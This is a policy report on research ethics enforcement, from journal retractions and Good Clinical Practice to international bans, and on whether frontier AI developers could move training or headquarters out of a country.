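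Trial registration did more than peer review to expose He Jiankui. His team entered the trial in China's public registry in November 2018, more than a year after it began recruiting couples, perhaps because a journal would have asked for an entry. MIT Technology Review found the documents there and broke the story on November 25. The following February, *The CRISPR Journal* retracted a paper by He and colleagues that proposed ethical principles for embryo editing, because they had not told the editors about their own experiment.

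Editors also missed the death of the child in Shanghai whose family had paid for an experimental gene-editing treatment. In February 2026, eleven months after she died, *Nature* published the team's experiments on mice and monkeys. A deputy editor told Retraction Watch (2026), a news site that tracks problems in published research, that the authors had never mentioned a planned trial in people. *Nature* therefore had no obvious reason to ask for a patient's consent form or a trial registration. But an earlier draft the team had posted online thanked the families of patients for their "participation and support", which might have prompted a question.

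According to Science Media Centre Spain, nobody had updated the trial's ClinicalTrials.gov entry since 2025. An editor who searched the registry would have found the trial but not the death. Retraction Watch's *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (2026), part of a joint investigation with *Science*, revealed that both the paper and the trial records also omitted the family's payments.

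Publication still mattered in this case, because the paper gave reporters a public account to compare with what the parents told them. After the death, the hospital had paid a modest fine and the lead researcher, Zilong Qiu, had faced no public sanction, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026). Within a week of the July 2026 investigation, *Nature* put a warning on the paper, and the university opened an inquiry. The authorities later dismissed two researchers, including Qiu.

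### Transplant research in China

For many years Chinese hospitals took most of their transplant organs from executed prisoners. International standards forbid this, because a prisoner awaiting execution can't freely consent. Wendy Rogers, a bioethicist at Macquarie University, and her colleagues examined whether journals had enforced those standards. Their 2019 study in *BMJ Open* covered 445 English-language papers, published between 2000 and April 2017, that described 85,477 heart, liver and lung transplants in mainland China.

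Rogers and colleagues found that 99% of the papers did not report that the donors had consented, and 92.5% did not say whether the organs came from executed prisoners. Yet 73% reported ethics committee approval, according to ScienceAlert, which is possible because a committee can review a study of transplant patients without asking about the donors. One paper's first author told the journal *PLOS ONE* that the team had studied only the recipients and had no part in donation or surgery. The editors' notice, *Retraction* (2019), adds that the team began recruiting patients before the date of the ethics approval.

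A missing statement does not prove that an organ came from a prisoner, but some of the explicit denials are very hard to believe. Gizmodo, citing the Guardian, reported that 19 of the studies included a statement that no prisoners' organs were used, even though they covered transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme.

Rogers and colleagues called for journals to retract the papers. ETAC, a group that campaigns against transplant abuse in China, reported in *Fifteen science papers retracted over suspicion authors used organs harvested from prisoners* that *PLOS ONE* and *Transplantation* soon retracted 15. Retractions then slowed, reaching 44 by October 2025, about a tenth of the total, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature*. At least 17 other papers still had expressions of concern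 from 2019 or 2020.

Part of the delay occurred because no one was responsible for following up. Rogers and colleagues did not contact the journals after publishing their study. Rogers credits the recent rise in retractions to an ETAC volunteer, Simone Francis, who emailed every journal named in the study in late 2024 and 2025. The publisher Elsevier says ETAC first told it of the problem in August 2023, and one of its journals retracted eight papers more than two years later.

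Editors usually can't establish where the organs came from, so they ask the authors to show that the donors consented and retract the paper if the authors can't. In another *PLOS ONE* case, *Retraction* (2019), the authors insisted that all the organs were donated voluntarily but sent no documents. In August 2026 *Molecular Oncology* withdrew a 2012 paper on patients who had received livers between 2002 and 2007. Its editors explain in *RETRACTION* (2026) that they could not verify the ethics approval or consent and had also found duplicated data. This may be unfair to authors who have lost old records, but otherwise editors would have to trust claims that nobody can check.

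It would have been much easier for journals to ask about donor consent before publication. Caplan, Rockman and Turka announced in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* in 2012 that the journal would no longer consider papers on human transplants without evidence of the donor's uncoerced consent. If other journals had done the same, there would have been far fewer papers to retract.

### Reaching researchers before they submit

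An editor usually sees a study only after the researchers have made the virus, implanted the embryo or treated the patient. A publication rule can therefore prevent harm only if researchers expect journals to refuse their work and care enough about publishing to change their plans. A company developing a product may care more about patents and investors, and a government laboratory may not want to publish at all.

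Researchers who want to publish in a journal can still announce their work first. Tonix issued a press release about its recreated horsepox virus in March 2017, about ten months before the paper appeared. Two other journals declined the paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it, after the journal's committee on research open to misuse judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. As with the unilateralist's curse, a paper can be published if just one editor is willing to accept it, even if others refuse. Preprint servers make it even easier to avoid journals, because scientists can post papers there before peer review and staff usually screen them only quickly.

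In its July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research, the U.S. government suggests that journals set up procedures for papers describing potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and that editors consider reviewing such papers more strictly than in ordinary peer review. If a journal asks authors to identify this work in their cover letters, researchers covered by the policy must describe their precautions and say whether their local review body has approved the work.

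The wording leaves the decision to journals. A more useful provision lets a project's risk plan include telling a publisher about the work before submitting a manuscript. An editor could then say early that the journal would not print certain details, although the experiment might already be finished. The duty to explain precautions doesn't apply to a foreign team without U.S. funding, so a journal would have to ask every author about precautions.

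Stricter journals could also make risky work harder to see. Researchers who expect a rejection may not write up their work, and surveys of published papers, like the one by Schuerger and colleagues, would then miss it.

### Ethics review at AI conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025 and accepted about a quarter. Authors fill in a checklist on whether an IRB approved any research on human subjects, how much compute the experiments used, and what safeguards apply to data or models with a high risk of misuse. Reviewers can flag a paper for a separate ethics review, and the programme chairs make the final decision.

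In 2021 reviewers flagged a few hundred of about 9,100 submissions. The organisers have presented ethics review mainly as a way to help authors improve their papers, and it has more often led to added explanations or changes to datasets than to rejection. Most of the concerns are about privacy, consent, bias and misuse, and reviewers do not decide whether a company should have trained a model.

The conference also judges papers largely apart from how their authors behaved. In December 2024 it gave a best paper award to a team whose lead author, a former intern at the Chinese company ByteDance, was being sued by the company for allegedly sabotaging colleagues' training runs. The organisers said the award committee had judged only the paper's scientific merit. Blind review protects unknown authors from prejudice, but it also makes it harder for reviewers to consider misconduct.

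Public anger can stop a publication when formal review doesn't. In April 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum to test whether the comments could change people's minds. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers decided not to publish after the forum protested, but they had already been experimenting on its users for months.

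Medical editors have also paid more attention to AI. ICMJE (2026) added a section on the use of AI in publishing, which covers how people write and review papers rather than how companies train models.

Frontier AI companies depend on journals and conferences much less than academics do. They usually describe new models in reports on their own websites, where they choose what to disclose. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety.

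The Chinese company DeepSeek submitted its R1 model to peer review, and *Nature* published the paper in September 2025. In response to the reviewers' questions, the company added information about the training data and the model's safety. This was useful, but DeepSeek had released R1 publicly in January, and users had downloaded it millions of times before the paper appeared.

Some companies have also become more reluctant to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made it harder for staff to publish results that might help competitors. Researchers there complained that this could hurt their careers, so conferences have a little influence over companies that want to hire and keep researchers. A conference could use that influence by asking who outside the company had reviewed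 a model before training. But a company could avoid the question by posting the paper on its own website or keeping the model secret.

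## Shared international standards for research and how they spread

A journal editor in London and a drug regulator in Washington can both ask a team in Shenzhen for ethics approval and informed consent because they work from the same few texts. Judges, doctors and officials wrote these texts over about fifty years, and most of the texts are not directly binding on anyone. Good clinical practice (GCP) has the most practical force, since a drug company has to follow it to use a trial to sell a medicine in the largest markets. Attempts to stop contested research worldwide have been much less successful.

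### The Nuremberg Code, Helsinki and CIOMS

In 1946 and 1947 an American military court in Nuremberg tried 23 German doctors and officials, many of them for deadly experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The judgment listed ten conditions for experiments on people, beginning with voluntary consent, which became known as the Nuremberg Code. No country had to enact the code, and it entered national law mainly through later texts, especially the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a treaty that forbids medical or scientific experiments without free consent. The American appeals court that revived the Kano families' case against Pfizer in 2009 also relied on the code as evidence of what international law forbids.

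The Nuremberg Code leaves it to the experimenter to decide whether an experiment is acceptable. The Declaration of Helsinki, adopted in 1964 by the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, began in much the same way, as guidance from doctors to doctors. The association added review by an independent committee in 1975. RAPS's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki Published for Comment* notes that the declaration does not legally bind countries, companies or individuals. Governments, funders and journals give it force by referring to it in their own rules.

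The World Medical Association last revised the Declaration of Helsinki in October 2024. According to its *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the working group had members from 19 countries, and 110 partners commented on the drafts. The new text addresses everyone involved in medical research, whereas earlier versions mainly addressed doctors. It also requires ethics committees in both the sponsor's country and the host country to approve international projects. If governments enforced that requirement, a sponsor would gain little by finding a lenient committee abroad, because the committee at home could still refuse.

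The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which WHO and UNESCO founded in 1949, wrote guidelines on how to apply the principles of the Declaration of Helsinki, particularly in poorer countries. The first version appeared in 1982 and the latest in 2016. Like the Declaration, the guidelines are not binding, but health ministries and ethics committees have borrowed from them when writing their own rules.

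*Human Rights Research and Ethics Review* reports that Helsinki, the CIOMS guidelines, GCP and the main American rules all require a committee to review research before it starts, and that the number of such committees in poorer countries has grown very quickly. HHS's *International*, a web page of the US office that oversees research on people, links to a list of research laws and guidelines from over 100 countries.

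Standards agree less closely on points that cost money. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* notes that CIOMS recommends compensation for participants injured in research, whereas American rules do not require it. A US presidential commission found that most other developed countries make sponsors or researchers provide or pay for treatment. The commission asked the American government to explain or change its position, but the government had not acted on the request when the article appeared.

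### How GCP became a condition of the drug market

In the 1980s a company that wanted to sell a drug in the United States, Europe and Japan had to satisfy three sets of rules, and sometimes had to repeat trials. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from all three formed what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The ICH issued E6, its guideline on good clinical practice, in 1996. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice* describes the guideline's purpose as helping regulators accept each other's trial results.

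E6 is much more specific than Helsinki about each party's duties. The sponsor monitors the trial, the investigator obtains consent and reports harm, the ethics committee reviews the plan, and all of them keep records that an inspector can check. The guideline is not law by itself, but Japan turned GCP into a binding ordinance in 1997, and EU law requires sponsors and investigators to take account of the ICH text. The FDA treats E6 as guidance but has its own binding definition of GCP for the foreign trials it accepts.

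These rules affect research well beyond the countries that made them. To meet the regulators' conditions on foreign data, a company writes GCP into its contract with a hospital abroad, and the hospital then has to find an ethics committee and keep the records GCP requires. The hospital's government may have no GCP law, but if it wants more trials, it has a good reason to pass one, since sponsors prefer countries where local rules already match what the FDA and the EMA require.

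ICH membership adds a further incentive, because a national regulator must apply three ICH guidelines, including E6, before it can join (SBE News, 2025). Nigeria and South Africa became members in November 2025 (SBE News, 2025). By June 2026, ICH had 25 members, including industry associations, and 43 observers (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, 2026).

ICH finished E6(R3), a thorough revision of its good clinical practice guideline, in January 2025. The drafters included industry representatives and regulators from the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada and Switzerland, according to Sidley's *International Council Finalizes Modernized Global Good Clinical Practice Guideline* (2025). Under the new version, sponsors should concentrate their checks on what most affects participants' safety and the reliability of the results. The revision took effect in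 the EU in July 2025, and Sidley's *U.S. FDA's Adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025) reported in December that the FDA had adopted it too. A second annex, for trials that take place partly outside clinics or use data from routine care, applies in the EU from January 15, 2027.

WHO published its own GCP guidelines in 1995, a year before ICH did, and left them unchanged for three decades. WHO's draft *Guidelines for Good Clinical Practice (GCP) for Trials on Pharmaceutical Products* (2026), released in June, takes the principles of E6(R3) as its reference standard and adds guidance for countries with fewer resources. WHO acknowledges that not all of its member states take part in ICH. Many governments may therefore end up with a text that other governments and the drug industry wrote, though WHO invited public comments on the draft.

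### What critics said the FDA gave up in 2008

In 2008 GCP also replaced an older FDA standard for foreign trials that sponsors ran without an investigational new drug application. The FDA had required these trials to follow either the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki or the host country's law, whichever protected participants better.

FDA's *Foreign Clinical Studies Not Conducted Under an Investigational New Drug Application* (2008) gives several reasons for replacing the Declaration of Helsinki with good clinical practice (GCP). GCP describes duties such as monitoring in more detail, and so gives more assurance that the data are sound. The World Medical Association could also change Helsinki at any time. The FDA already disagreed with the 2000 version, under which researchers should compare a new treatment with the best current one and use a placebo only if no proven treatment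 exists. American law requires "adequate and well-controlled" trials, and the FDA thought Helsinki's placebo rule conflicted with this. FDA Law Blog's *Fighting Back Against “The Constant Gardener” Perception* (2008) explains the agency's worry that without placebos it could be harder to judge whether a drug was safe and effective.

Critics thought the FDA was removing an ethical standard because the agency found it inconvenient. Public Citizen's *Letter Urging FDA Not to Undermine the Declaration of Helsinki* called this a "long-held goal" of the agency. In *The Lancet*, Jonathan Kimmelman, Charles Weijer and Eric Meslin described the change as "troubling", according to McGill University's *Change in FDA's ethical guidelines for clinical trials troubling*. Goodyear, Lemmens and colleagues wrote in *Does the FDA have the authority to trump the Declaration of Helsinki?* (2009) that the change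 had more to do with "imperialism than harmonisation".

The most important loss critics identified was the care owed to people in a trial's comparison group. *Goozner on the FDA and the Declaration of Helsinki* (Obasogie, 2008) summarises the journalist Merrill Goozner's concern that these patients would now be entitled only to the care they could otherwise get locally. In a poor country that may be nothing, as it was for most women in the AZT trials. People who commented on the draft rule also complained that GCP did not cover conflicts of interest or the duty to publish results. They objected too that regulators and drug companies had written E6, while 82 national medical associations backed Helsinki.

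The FDA replied that other American rules covered conflicts of interest and the reporting of results, and that anyone could comment on ICH drafts. It also pointed out that it had never required trials under its own supervision in the United States to follow Helsinki. Several people had suggested requiring both standards, but the FDA answered that a reference to Helsinki would add no protection and that an outdated version could confuse sponsors. The risk of confusion seems a weak reason, because the agency could have reprinted the passages it wanted to keep. The claim that Helsinki would add no protection is hard to accept for comparison groups, because the 1989 text guaranteed every patient in a study the best proven treatment and the FDA's definition of GCP does not.

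But the old rule may not have protected these patients very well either. In 2001, while it was still in force, the American company Discovery Laboratories planned to give a placebo to some premature babies in Latin America who had a dangerous lung condition, although effective drugs existed. The company changed the design after Public Citizen publicised it. The World Medical Association has since accepted placebos in some trials where a proven treatment exists, if there are strong scientific reasons and participants face no added risk of serious harm. So the 2008 change probably affected who sets the standard more than how most trials treated their participants.

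### The unused power to recognise foreign review

Good Clinical Practice (GCP) lets regulators share one standard. National systems can also fit together when one country accepts another's review as good enough. The American rules on publicly funded human research have always allowed this. The head of a US agency may accept a foreign institution's procedures in place of the American ones if they give protection "at least equivalent" to the American rules.

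HHS's *Report of the Equivalent Protections Working Group* (2003) described how this could work. Officials would identify what the American rules protect people from, judge whether the foreign institution protected them equally well, and, if it did, approve its procedures, which the institution would promise to follow. Those procedures could differ from the American ones in some details. For instance, American rules usually require a signed consent form, but an institution in a place where signing an official document is intimidating might obtain valid consent in another way.

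Yet HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2006) states that the department had never found any foreign procedures equivalent. HHS's *Assurance Process FAQs* still say that without such a finding, foreign institutions must follow the American rules in any research the department funds, even if they have formally committed to GCP. For example, the American rules limit when a committee can use a quicker form of review to renew its approval, but GCP does not.

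The power may have gone unused because the department has little to gain from it. Foreign institutions that want the money already accept American rules, and officials who declared another system equivalent would take some of the blame for any scandal there. Public Citizen's *Letter Opposing U.S. Government Efforts to Declare Some Foreign Ethics Approval Procedures* also objected that the aim was to end American ethics review for some studies. *Enhancing Reciprocity, Equity and Quality of Ethics Review for Multisite Research* notes that governments use equivalence in financial regulation and for transfers of personal data. In those areas, large businesses lose money when countries don't recognise each other's rules, and they press governments to act.

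### Oviedo and the ban on heritable changes

Article 13 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on human rights and biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention, permits changes to the human genome only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The convention binds the countries that ratify it, and they must provide suitable penalties in their own law.

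The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 31 ratifications by November 2025. Six more countries had signed without ratifying, including Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Britain, Germany and Russia had not signed, nor had the United States, Canada, Japan or Australia, which could have joined without being members of the Council. Britain thought the convention too strict because it forbids creating embryos for research, while many Germans thought it too lax, largely because it allows some research on people who cannot consent. Both governments could have accepted a ban on editing babies, but they could not join the convention for that ban alone.

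Countries can also ratify the convention and exempt themselves from parts that conflict with their existing law. Armenia did this in October 2025 for the article on choosing a child's sex, because its law lets families with three children of the same sex choose the sex of their next child. No international inspectors check what clinics do. The convention also has little effect on the relocation that people now worry about, since American startups have talked about the United Arab Emirates and Honduras, which are not parties to it.

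### The cloning declaration and the WHO framework

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning to produce a baby. Almost every government opposed such cloning, but the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research. Britain, China, South Korea and others wanted to leave that decision to each country, and neither group would accept a treaty on the other's terms.

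In March 2005, after more than three years, the General Assembly settled for a declaration, adopted by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". It is not binding, and governments that permit research cloning can say their laws already comply. Countries that were funding such research voted against the declaration and continued their funding. A treaty banning only the cloning of babies would probably have attracted many more countries, but supporters of the wider ban feared it would make research cloning look acceptable.

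After the He Jiankui case, WHO appointed an expert committee, which published a governance framework and recommendations in July 2021. WHO has no power to prohibit research, so the committee concentrated on making it visible. It backed an international registry of genome-editing trials and recommended a confidential channel for reporting illegal or unsafe work, a channel that Craig Mello and others had lacked in 2018. It also recommended that genome-editing research take place only in countries with proper rules and oversight.

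A reporting channel is a sensible remedy for concealment, but it would do less about a clinic that works openly in a country that doesn't prohibit the work. Researchers can also stay out of a registry unless funders and journals require registration.

### Iron in the ocean

Planktos, a California company, made the clearest attempt to choose a legal system for an environmental experiment. In 2007 it announced that it would spread iron in the sea near the Galápagos Islands. Iron can make plankton bloom, and the plankton absorb carbon dioxide, so the company hoped to sell carbon credits. Under American law on ocean dumping, an American ship would have needed a permit. Planktos told officials that it might use a ship registered elsewhere, which would have put the work beyond that law.

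The US government took Planktos's ocean fertilisation plan to the other parties to the London Convention, a 1972 treaty on dumping waste at sea, and its stricter 1996 successor, the London Protocol. According to IMO's *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*, a history from the UN shipping agency that hosts both treaties, the parties agreed in November 2007 that they could regulate such work and that large operations were not justified. In 2008 they resolved that countries should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research, and in 2010 they added a framework for assessing proposals. Planktos had by then given up. It blamed its critics and a lack of money, so the treaty parties' objections may have helped mainly by scaring off investors.

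Despite the resolutions, a Canadian company released about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific west of Canada in July 2012, with help from Russ George, who had run Planktos. Authorities in Canada, which was a party to the protocol, investigated, and the other parties issued a statement of concern.

In October 2013 the parties agreed to make their rules binding. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* describes a new article that prohibits listed kinds of marine geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale interference with the sea) unless the protocol allows a country to permit them. Only ocean fertilisation is listed, and it can be permitted only for research. The amendment takes effect once two-thirds of the parties accept it, according to PortNews (2013), which counted 43 parties at the time. Britain was the first to accept it, in 2016 (Marine Link, 2016). Only a handful of countries had followed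 by 2025, so the amendment was still not in force twelve years after its adoption. It would bind only the countries that accept it, and the United States has never ratified the protocol.

Even a binding rule would leave a gap. Parties to the protocol have to control ships that fly their flag or load material in their ports, but a company could hire a ship from a country outside the protocol and load the iron there. Closing this gap would take more members or a ban on selling carbon credits from unapproved projects. The ban would remove most of the reason to do the work.

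### Why GCP spread further than the bans

| Standard | Reward for complying | Who checks | Agreement on aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCP | Trial data can support sales in the main drug markets | Drug regulators inspect trial sites | Strong on reliable data, weaker on what participants are owed |
| Oviedo Convention | None directly | Each country for itself | Weak on embryo research |
| UN cloning declaration | None | Nobody | Strong on cloned babies, weak on research cloning |
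| WHO genome-editing framework | None directly | Nobody, though there is a registry | Fairly strong for now, weaker on whether to permit editing later |
| London Protocol amendment | A possible research permit | Each country, for its own ships and ports | Strong on large projects |

GCP had several advantages. Regulators from three large markets could start it without waiting for anyone else, whereas one reluctant country can block a treaty. Companies wanted a common standard because it saved them from repeating trials. Regulators could also inspect a site and refuse its data, as they did in 2015 with data GVK had produced for its customers.

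The comparison is a little unfair to the bans, which require people to give something up. GCP sets out how to do something companies already want to do, so it was likely to spread more easily. There are also too few cases to tell which of GCP's advantages mattered most. The London Protocol suggests that agreement on aims is not enough, since its parties reached a common position within months, but most then failed to ratify it.

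A good outcome can also follow a weak international text without being caused by it. Nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby since the UN adopted its declaration on human cloning in 2005, but national laws and the technical difficulty of cloning probably explain this better than the declaration does.

### Research ethics as a model for AI

Several writers have proposed that AI developers adopt practices from research ethics. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2019 that the digital technology industry should borrow medicine's ethical codes, ethics committees and respect for people's choices. Medicine adopted these largely after scandals, and she hoped technology companies could learn from that history.

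Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford tested a version of this idea. They asked AI researchers seeking money from a university institute to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel reviewed the answers before the institute released any funds. It reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, and 58% of the researchers surveyed felt that it had influenced their project's design. This suggests that review can address risks to people outside a study, which the Common Rule tells IRBs not to consider. But researchers had to complete the review to get funding, and that condition would not affect a company that pays for its own AI training.

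Brent Mittelstadt, also at Oxford, made the best-known case against the analogy in 2019. He argued that medicine has a common aim in the patient's health, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and enforceable legal duties for its professionals, and that AI development had none of these to the same degree. He warned that agreement on broad principles could hide deep disagreement about what they require. A survey that year by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena supports his warning. The 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines they found converged on principles such as transparency and fairness but differed on what these meant and how to apply them. Mittelstadt's point about legal duties has weakened since, at least in Europe, where the Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models.

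Research ethics has the same weakness. Germany issued fairly strict guidelines on human experiments in 1931, and they formally remained in force while doctors experimented on prisoners. Modern rules differ more in coverage and enforcement than in wording. *A World Health Organization tool for assessing research ethics oversight systems* records whether a country's law requires committee review of all health research involving people, only some of it, such as government-funded studies, or none. Countries in all three groups can endorse the Declaration of Helsinki. Even where review is compulsory, committees may not ask the important question, as may have happened with the Chinese transplant studies.

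The philosopher Luciano Floridi has applied the term "ethics dumping" to AI, where it describes companies doing contested work in countries with weaker rules and bringing the results home. If both countries had adopted the same text but had no shared enforcement, a company could do this and still truthfully say that both follow the same principles.

Good Clinical Practice (GCP) is the more useful precedent for AI because it comes with records, inspections and a penalty that companies care about. But it emerged after regulators had spent decades learning what a sound trial looks like, whereas AI regulators are still working out which records would show that a developer had trained a model carefully. If they agreed on a standard before knowing that, companies could meet it without making their models any safer.

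## What would have to move for frontier AI training to leave a country

A company that dislikes a country's rules on AI training can relocate, or it can stay and train its models abroad. Relocating means moving its headquarters, staff, money and models, while doing a single training run abroad may require only a contract with a foreign data centre. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a site's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can use many sites remotely.

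A company can avoid a country's review of training on its territory by moving the training run abroad, but if the country reviews whatever its companies train anywhere, the company itself has to leave. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares dozens of countries' connections to the AI supply chain through their companies and through activity on their territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but activity on Swiss soil accounts for only one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position held by its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of connection alone gives a government control.

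### Six inputs and how easily each moves

Training a frontier model takes chips, a data centre, power, staff, capital and usually the weights of earlier models. Chips are the scarcest of these. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI uses customs and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is growing, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that it reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful. The European Union has less than 5% of high-performance AI compute, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). The building and power times below come from the same study.

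| Input | How easily it moves | Where most of it is | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Portable, but a frontier developer uses hundreds of thousands or more | The United States | Depends on the queue for new chips |
| Data centre | Fixed | The United States | From approval to first operation, about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany |
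| Power | Fixed, apart from on-site generators | Wherever the grid has spare capacity | 1 to 3 years for a US grid connection, 5 to 7 in Britain, up to 10 in the Netherlands |
| Staff | Individuals can go wherever they can get a visa | Mainly the San Francisco area, with large groups in London and China | Months for one person, longer for a whole team |
| Model weights | Quick to copy | On the servers of developers and their cloud providers | Weeks or months of new training |
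| Capital | Quick to transfer unless a government freezes it | US investors and stock markets, with large state funds in the Gulf | Probably a year or more for a new stock market listing |

A company that had to build abroad would wait about two years even in the fastest country. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million of its roughly $10 billion value. Doubling its electricity price would cost it less. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the initial spending and cost much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour are a weak reason to move.

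Delaying one training run for a review would usually cost a developer much less than delaying the construction of a data centre, because the developer could use the same chips for other work in the meantime. Few companies would build a data centre abroad to avoid three months of review, but they might rent an existing one, which would make the cost of moving in the relocation inequality far lower. About 18% of the world's compute is outside both the United States and China, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. The compute for a single run therefore exists elsewhere, although a developer would need to find enough of it in one place or link several sites.

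### Whether the United States could stop a company leaving

Anders Woodruff argued in 2026 that the president could easily stop a leading AI developer from leaving the United States, and probably would (*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, Redwood Research). He considers a company that wants to escape American leverage entirely, which would require moving its chips, employees, money and intellectual property.

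Woodruff's argument starts with export controls. AI chips already fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the president can tighten without Congress, and carrying a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it. Smugglers do get chips into China, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had arrived that way by the end of 2025. But Woodruff points out that smugglers often work in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer would have to move millions of chips under close government scrutiny. The largest American sites are also hard to hide, since Epoch AI tracks their construction with satellite images and permits.

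A departing company could leave its old chips behind and buy new ones. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the chips sold over the next year will provide about one and a half times as much computing power as all those sold so far. The company could therefore rebuild within a few years if manufacturers were willing to supply it. Woodruff replies that the US government could pressure manufacturers to refuse by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment and software. This is probably the best part of his case, because the company would have almost nowhere else to buy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

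Woodruff also relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Even if a company left its chips behind, the president could then block its payments to foreign landlords, suppliers and banks. People who deliberately break the law can go to prison.

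These powers are less certain than the export controls. The threat must come at least substantially from outside the country, but this one would start with an American company's decision. The law also exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal courts relied on that exemption to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights are information too. Courts have since ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, but Woodruff thinks this matters little, because a tariff is a tax and he is describing a prohibition. The company might eventually win in court, but by then it could have spent months without access to its money.

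Its dependence on American suppliers is easier to confirm. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. The US government could forbid those five firms from serving a company that had left, even from their data centres abroad. International banks that want to do business in the United States would have a similar reason to drop the company. Google is an exception because it owns its chips, but it has far more to lose in the United States.

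The last part of Woodruff's argument concerns political will. He compares a frontier developer leaving the United States to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. He notes that the White House calls AI dominance a "national security imperative", and that the Biden administration made a rule, since rescinded, requiring companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States. An obvious objection is that the current government lets companies sell many advanced chips abroad. Woodruff answers that chip sales bring profits home and that a later government can stop them, while a company that has left is hard to get back. This is a good answer if a company leaves suddenly, but it is weaker if the company moves gradually.

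Woodruff's claim that the government would block moves even to allied countries has the least support. His precedents are American pressure on foreign banks to disclose Americans' accounts, on allies to restrict chip sales to China, and on European companies to obey sanctions against Iran. In these cases the United States wanted help against tax evasion or a rival state, and none involved an American company trying to move to a friendly country.

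Many American companies have moved their legal home to a country such as Ireland to save tax. The US government mostly responded by changing the tax rules, which led Pfizer to abandon a $160 billion merger with Dublin-based Allergan in 2016. But those companies usually kept much of their business in the United States, and officials would worry more about losing a leading AI developer than a drug company's tax address. If the developer left over a dispute with the government, officials would probably ban it from taking the technology to Canada or Britain. If it negotiated first, the government might settle for conditions on who could use the models.

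### Could Europe attract a frontier developer?

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, over the terms for using its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would declare the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence contracts. Some Europeans suggested inviting it to move to Europe. That March, Leicht argued in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that this was hopeless in the short term. The EU's public AI computing network had about 57,000 accelerators (specialised AI chips), while Anthropic had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online in a single American project.

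That comparison understates Europe's capacity because it compares public computers with a private project. Stanford HAI counts compute equal to 17.1 million H100s worldwide, so the EU's share of under 5% would be at most about 855,000, including private data centres. A Trainium2 has roughly two-thirds of an H100's computing power, so Anthropic's million chips equal about 670,000 H100s. On these figures the two totals are fairly close, but Anthropic would need most of the EU's compute to replace this one project, and it also uses Google's cloud. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, however, find that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana.

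Europe is adding capacity slowly. The European Commission plans several "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, so one would hold more chips than the whole public network that Leicht described. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that construction had not begun on any of them as of June 2026.

Capital is the other obstacle in Leicht's account. Anthropic was preparing to go public in New York, ideally before OpenAI did, and moving would have meant starting again on a smaller exchange. He also expected the US government to retaliate by restricting the company's access to American data centres. He thought a public invitation would give Anthropic no bargaining power, since everyone knew it could not leave, and would make it look disloyal.

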